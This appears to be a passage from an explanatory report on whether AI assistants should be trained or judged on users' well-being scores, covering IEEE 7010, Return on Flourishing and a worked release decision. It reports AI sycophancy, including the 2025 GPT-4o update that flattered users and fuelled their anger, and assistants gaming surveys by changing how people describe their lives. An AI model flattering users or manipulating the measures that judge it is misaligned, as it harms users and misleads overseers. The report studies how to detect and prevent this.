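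A well-being survey would have caught some of these failures. A traveller with no ticket finds out at the airport, and someone whose drug use has got worse may well report it two months later. A delayed survey therefore corrects for harm that users eventually notice, but not for false beliefs they never recognise. When Williams and colleagues trained over longer conversations of up to ten steps, they didn't see much more harm. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

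OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example with real users. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

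Before release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. The trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These depended on much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the model was now too eager to please. A developer that trained an assistant on the flourishing measure and then checked the result with the same 12 questions would have the same problem.

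The episode doesn't show how much of the damage came from the ratings. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That diagnosis supports asking users again after several weeks, at least as a check.

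*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another project, whose reward model predicts how often users will give a reply a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. These reactions were also associated with users staying longer. However, the researchers warn that this reward alone would favour a positive tone too heavily, and they combine it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A model can therefore predict a measure almost perfectly even when the measure covers only a small part of what matters, and a model that predicted flourishing scores just as well would need the same caution.

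### Whether a broad score fails later than engagement

Supporters of well-being targets can reply that every target has these problems, that an assistant has to be optimised for something, and that engagement or instant approval is hardly safer. They can argue for choosing the target that does the least damage, on the grounds that a score covering health, relationships and purpose should go wrong later than one that counts minutes of use.

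Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives this reply some support. If their four equally valuable goods have the same limit on resources and none can fall below zero, a machine that fully optimises a score covering one good brings the total value to 10. The total is 14.1 when the score covers two goods, 17.3 when it covers three and 20 when it covers all four. People who start at 16 therefore end up better off under the three-good score and much worse off under the one-good score.

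Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete score can safely guide small changes. The score has to cover the goods that currently matter most to the person relative to the resources they take, and the machine must not waste any of the other goods. Minutes of use would rarely meet the first condition, since few people value time with an assistant for its own sake. The flourishing measure might meet it for someone who is lonely or ill, but it wouldn't for a contented user who is losing the ability to make decisions alone, because the score omits what matters most to that person.

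An assistant can raise a well-being score just by changing how people answer the survey, so the score can end up recording only how people describe themselves. Engagement lacks this weakness because an assistant can't increase the time people spend with it unless they actually spend that time. Engagement can therefore be an accurate record of what people did even if it is a poor goal.

Asking about more areas of life helps little against this, because the same person answers every question, and anything that makes them generally more positive raises all the answers at once. If an assistant raised each of the 12 flourishing answers by 0.1 points, the average would also rise by 0.1, more than it would from the half-point improvement in relationships. Frey and Gallus recommend using many indicators because governments find it harder to manipulate several than one. That works when the indicators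 come from different sources, such as tax records, hospitals and surveys, but twelve questions on one form are closer to a single source.

Some supporters of measuring well-being accept part of this argument. Ruan and colleagues want flourishing to be a main test of whether AI succeeds, but they don't offer their measures as a ready-made reward function and think pilots and independent validation have to come first. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment*, want AI developers to assess their effects on well-being but treat indicators as only part of a larger set of tools, because metrics encourage gaming.

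A broad flourishing score is easiest to justify when it is optimised only lightly and the assistant has little influence over users' answers. A developer choosing once between two versions, neither trained on the survey, has good reason to prefer that score to minutes of use. If the developer trains a persuasive model on the score for months, this advantage could disappear, because it may be easier for the model to change how users describe their lives than to improve them.

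## Rules for using the scores without maximising them

A developer can use well-being scores to look for problems, or to decide whether a finished version of a model is fit for release, without training the model to raise them. Existing proposals differ mainly in what the developer has to do when a score is bad.

### IEEE 7010

In May 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7010, a standard for assessing how AI affects well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the working group that wrote it, describe it in their paper *IEEE 7010* as the first international standard of its kind. The standard is a "recommended practice", so companies that adopt it should follow its procedures but don't have to, as they would with IEEE's strictest standards.

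The procedure is a well-being impact assessment with five activities:

1. The company works out what the system is for, who will use it and who else it might affect. It then interviews these people about possible benefits and harms. For a school product, they would include students, teachers, parents and administrators.
2. It builds a dashboard of indicators from twelve domains, such as health, work, culture and government. For each indicator it records the source, the reason for choosing it and any changes to it.
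3. It collects data before people start using the system and at intervals afterwards, both from those affected and from similar people for comparison.
4. It analyses the results and uses them to improve the system.
5. It repeats the process and revises the dashboard as it learns more.

The indicators come from established well-being measures, and companies that adapt them should stay close to the originals. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) gives the example of a developer that identifies the environment as a concern and increased air pollution as a possible effect. None of the three well-being questionnaires for individuals would lead a developer to measure how its product affects the air other people breathe.

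This breadth makes it less likely that a company will overlook an important good. But the company still chooses its own indicators, and the procedure doesn't specify how bad a result must be before the company has to act. Schiff and colleagues explain that the right response depends on the product. A company could therefore complete all five activities, find that its users had become lonelier, and carry on selling the product. A company that does respond risks gradually turning the dashboard into a target if it adjusts its assistant after every round until the scores improve.

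Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024), in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, add that the standard doesn't help designers turn a finding into a change to the product. They propose a design method for doing this, which they tried with novice designers. Experts rated the resulting ideas moderately high for feasibility and for how plausibly they would improve well-being, but nobody measured their actual effect on well-being. The paper also points out that well-being changes slowly while AI systems optimise quickly. A developer may have replaced an assistant before the results of a six-month survey about it are ready.

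There is little evidence that companies use IEEE 7010. Schiff and colleagues knew of no case studies in 2020, when the standard was new. IEEE (2020) lists the standard as active but shows no current projects for its working group. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes it, which shows recognition but not use. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* aims to continue the work with practical guides, recommended indicators and pilot projects, but its page reports no results from companies that have applied the standard.

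### Repeated assessment by outsiders

Havrda and Rakova build on the IEEE procedure and borrow a method governments use to assess regulations, which is to estimate the effects in advance and measure them afterwards. They have reason not to rely on a fixed set of indicators, because the indicators could be gamed and some effects appear that nobody predicted.

Their example is a company developing an assistant that suggests games, reading and online content to parents and young children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families but worries that parents will spend less time with their children. It consults parents, nurseries, local government and civil society groups, and returns to them regularly to revise the list of effects. Suppose it first measures only how often families read together. If nursery teachers later notice that some children have stopped inventing their own games, the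 company can add a measure of independent play.

Revising the list in this way helps with omitted goods, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to a fixed score. But revision works only if somebody notices the loss in time. Teachers may notice a change in how children play, while a false belief that users share with their friends could go unnoticed for years.

Havrda and Rakova also want governments or non-profit organisations to build a shared monitoring system, because few companies have all the expertise needed. The operators would help each company decide what data to collect and how often. To measure the AI's effects, a company might introduce it in one of two similar regions and compare them. An outside operator would make it harder for the company to drop an indicator after a bad result. But companies would join voluntarily and see their results first, in confidence, so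 they could still ignore the findings. Havrda and Rakova expect concern for reputation, and perhaps future regulation, to give companies a reason to take part.

### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues propose a test that an AI system would have to pass. Its central quantity, Return on Flourishing (RoF), compares the change in flourishing, Δ*F*, with the cost of the resources used, *C*:

RoF = Δ*F* / *C*

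Flourishing here is a weighted sum of six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. The simplest formula subtracts the earlier level from the later one, which would give an assistant released during a pandemic credit for the recovery. The paper therefore also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI.

Ranking projects by points gained per dollar can favour cheap ones that achieve little. Suppose one improvement to an assistant costs $2 million and raises the scores of 100,000 users by 0.05 points each, or 5,000 points in all. Another costs $200,000 and raises the same users' scores by 0.01 points each, or 1,000 points in all. The second gains twice as many points per $1,000 (5 rather than 2.5), but its total gain is only a fifth as large. A developer that can afford either should also compare the total gains.

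Ruan and colleagues don't consider a positive return sufficient. They would ordinarily approve a system only if it met five conditions:

| Condition | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing rises overall, compared with what would have happened without the system | Crediting the AI with changes that had other causes | Whether people's lives improved or only their answers |
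| No important domain falls below a threshold agreed in advance | A large gain in one domain hiding a serious loss in another | Losses of goods that no domain covers |
| No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss | A good average hiding harm to a minority | Groups too small to measure |
| The result holds under other weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about causes | Analysts choosing whatever favours the product | Errors that all the measures share |
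| The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives | Approving a poor design because it is better than nothing | Alternatives that nobody considered |

Under this proposal, the company deploying the system should agree the thresholds openly with the people affected, rather than set them alone. The thresholds are an improvement on IEEE 7010 because a bad result now has a consequence. The practical difficulty is the number of comparisons. Checking six domains in ten groups for losses takes 60 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless system will produce three on average. Stricter tests would reduce the false alarms but miss more real losses.

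### Flourishing as an objective

Ruan and colleagues also propose building flourishing into what AI systems optimise. If Π stands for a conventional goal such as profit, engagement or output, the system would maximise

*R* = α Π + β *F*

where α and β are weights. As AI makes production cheap and abundant, β would approach 1 and flourishing would become the dominant goal. Yet the same paper denies that its measure is a ready-made reward function, and warns against using RoF as "an autonomous scalar objective".

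Reading the formula as a long-term aim and the denial as a description of the present does not reconcile them, because *R* leaves out the thresholds. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, but more validation would not remove the conflict. With equal weights, a 10-point gain in Π makes up for a 10-point loss in *F*. Even if Π had no weight, better finances could make up for worse relationships, because *F* is itself a weighted sum. Maximising *R* would therefore permit the trades that the second and third conditions forbid.

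The developer could add the thresholds as constraints and maximise *R* only while every domain stays above its floor. This would limit the damage, but optimisation could still push the domains with low weights down to their floors. An assistant could also keep a domain above its floor by influencing how people describe it. The five conditions are safer as a check that people apply to a finished system than as part of its training objective.

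### A hypothetical workplace

The paper illustrates the conditions with an imaginary service company that introduces AI into customer support, analysis and administration, changing about 2,000 jobs. The company introduces the system one business unit at a time over twelve months and uses the units still waiting as a comparison group. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the project makes money. But the workers report less autonomy, financial security, contact with teammates and meaning in their work.

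Under the five conditions, the company has to redesign the project, even though it would count as a success in an ordinary business case. The company could guarantee retraining, let workers help plan the new workflow, or share the gains through better pay. It then measures the new design against the same baseline and expands it only if it meets the conditions.

The case shows how a floor can change a decision, but the numbers are invented, and a real trial would be harder to interpret. Workers who knew that low scores could win them better terms would have a reason to report lower well-being, much as citizens might under a national happiness target. Keeping individual answers confidential, as Ruan and colleagues recommend, protects workers from retaliation but doesn't remove this incentive, because the group's average still affects the decision. The units still waiting for the AI would also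 know it was coming. If worry lowered their scores by 0.1 standard deviations while the AI lowered scores in the first units by 0.3, the company would measure a loss of only 0.2.

### Letting people choose their own goods

Thresholds agreed with the people affected are still the same for everyone. Laukkonen and colleagues want individuals and communities to decide for themselves what an AI should help them achieve. Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, while others may authorise it to remind them of their long-term goals when their immediate wishes conflict with those goals. A user who is happy without close friends could tell the assistant not to encourage them to meet people.

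Laukkonen and colleagues hope AI will make people more autonomous, skilled and resilient, as well as more satisfied with life. One measure they suggest is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while teaching them enough to do it alone later, or to supervise it expertly. They also want assistants to admit uncertainty and set out the trade-offs in a decision, so that users remain responsible for their own choices.

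To make room for different values, Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which organisations other than the AI developer supply them. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and independent auditors would check whether the model followed it. The paper also describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a representative group of about 1,000 people to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on these principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. Laukkonen and colleagues would like similar groups to discuss which ideas of well-being a model should support.

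These arrangements would make it harder for one company to impose its list of goods on everyone. They offer less protection against an assistant that tells people what they want to hear. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, a small majority chose the agreeable one, and a market in values might also reward agreeableness. Someone who comes to rely on reassurance may also keep choosing it. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may resist a user's wishes for the user's long-term good, but do not answer the question.

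They reject turning flourishing into a single reward signal, but also look for early signs of long-term benefit, such as a change in how autonomous, competent or connected to others a user feels. All three feelings depend on how people see themselves, so flattery could raise them too.

### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer that uses one questionnaire to train or select its assistants can hold back another measure for the final check. The second measure should be of a different kind. An assistant that has taught people to describe their lives more favourably will probably raise their scores on both the WHOQOL-BREF and the flourishing measure, but that won't help them pass a test of what they can do without the assistant.

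A held-back measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an assistant that damages users' skills has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace the test from time to time, or ask an outside organisation to run it.

Manheim discusses several defences against gaming, including secrecy, random selection and choosing the metric after the work is done. He notes that these can make an evaluation less fair and transparent, and so reduce trust in it. Well-being questionnaires are public, so a developer can't keep the questions secret. But it can publish a list of acceptable measures and have an outsider pick one at random after training ends. If the outsider picks before anyone sees users' answers, the developer can't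 choose the measure that makes its product look best.

Rotating the questions is another form of random selection. The WHOQOL-100 has four questions for each facet, and the developer could give each user one of the four at random. Training would then be less likely to exploit a particular wording. Some questions will get higher answers than others, but this affects versions A and B equally if both groups receive the same mixture. However, the developer could no longer compare the scores with published results for the short form. Rotation also doesn't correct for an assistant that makes people more positive in general.

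### Behaviour and users' own weights

Records of what people do can reveal a problem that doesn't show in their survey answers. If users report better friendships but see their friends less often, the developer should interview them to find out why, since the reason may be harmless, such as fewer but longer evenings together. Maximising a behavioural measure can also harm users. An assistant rewarded for how often users meet other people might nag them into seeing acquaintances they dislike.

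Equal weights suit some people badly, so the developer can let users weight the domains themselves. The developer should collect these weights before anyone tries the new version, because otherwise an assistant could persuade people to care most about whatever it had improved. Personal weights still allow a gain in one domain to make up for a loss in another, so the developer needs to combine them with floors.

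However, floors can conflict with personal choice. A monk who has given up his possessions might fall below a floor for financial security without wanting help. A floor on the average change across a group avoids this problem, because it doesn't require each person to reach a certain level.

### A release decision

Suppose the developer wants to replace its older assistant with version A or version B. It picked both from a larger set of candidates using the 12-question flourishing measure, so that measure is no longer an independent check. The developer therefore saves the blind-marked test suggested earlier, in which people write a difficult message without help, for the final decision.

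Before the trial, the developer agrees on three rules with a panel of users and outside experts, and publishes them. A new version must raise the flourishing average compared with the older assistant. The whole 95% confidence interval for the change must also lie above −0.10 standard deviations in each of the six domains, and above −0.20 on the writing test. If both new versions qualify, the developer chooses the one with the higher flourishing average.

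The developer randomly assigns 2,500 people to each of the three assistants. After two months it surveys all of them, including those who have stopped using the product, and 2,000 in each group reply. It gives the writing test to 800 of these, chosen at random. The table shows invented results, in standard deviations above or below the older assistant. The margins for the questionnaire assume that the developer also surveyed everyone at the start, and that first and final scores correlate at 0.8 for the average and 0.6 for each domain.

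| Measure | Version A | Version B | Margin of error | Interval must lie above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing average | +0.12 | +0.05 | ±0.04 | 0 |
| Happiness | +0.15 | −0.03 | ±0.05 | −0.10 |
| Health | +0.05 | +0.03 | ±0.05 | −0.10 |
| Meaning | +0.10 | +0.05 | ±0.05 | −0.10 |
| Character | +0.14 | +0.01 | ±0.05 | −0.10 |
| Relationships | +0.10 | +0.15 | ±0.05 | −0.10 |
| Finances | +0.01 | +0.02 | ±0.05 | −0.10 |
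| Writing test (held back) | −0.22 | +0.03 | ±0.10 | −0.20 |

Version A has the higher average questionnaire score and passes every floor, but its users did worse on the writing test, with an interval from −0.32 to −0.12, so it fails the third rule. A developer with only the questionnaire would release A. Version B's users may be slightly less happy than users of the older assistant, but the interval, from −0.08 to +0.02, is within the limit. B also passes the other rules, so the developer releases it.

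Unlike choosing the version with the highest score, the rules can also leave the developer with no new version to release. If B's result for happiness had been −0.06, the interval would have reached −0.11, and the developer would have kept the older assistant while it worked on another version.

People who didn't reply could change part of this result. If the 500 missing people in B's group were 0.2 standard deviations worse off than those missing from the older assistant's group, B's average gain would disappear. To check for a difference of that size, the developer would need answers from nearly 400 of the 500 in each group, which is unlikely even if it pays them well. Missing replies are much less likely to overturn A's loss on the writing test, because the missing people would need to have done almost 0.9 standard deviations better with A to cancel it out.

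The trial is also too small to rule out harm to every group of users. Each arm has only about 200 respondents from the 10% of users with the lowest starting scores. Without adjusting for starting scores, the margin of error for this group is about ±0.2, so even a result of zero couldn't rule out a fall of 0.10. The developer would need at least 770 of these users in each arm to rule that out. It could recruit more of them before releasing B, or release B gradually and keep surveying the people who started with low scores.

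Once the product team knows that A failed the writing test, it may train the next version to coach users in writing difficult messages. This could be a real improvement, but the test would no longer show whether users were losing other skills. For the next release, the developer should hold back a different test, such as asking people to find the mistake in some advice.
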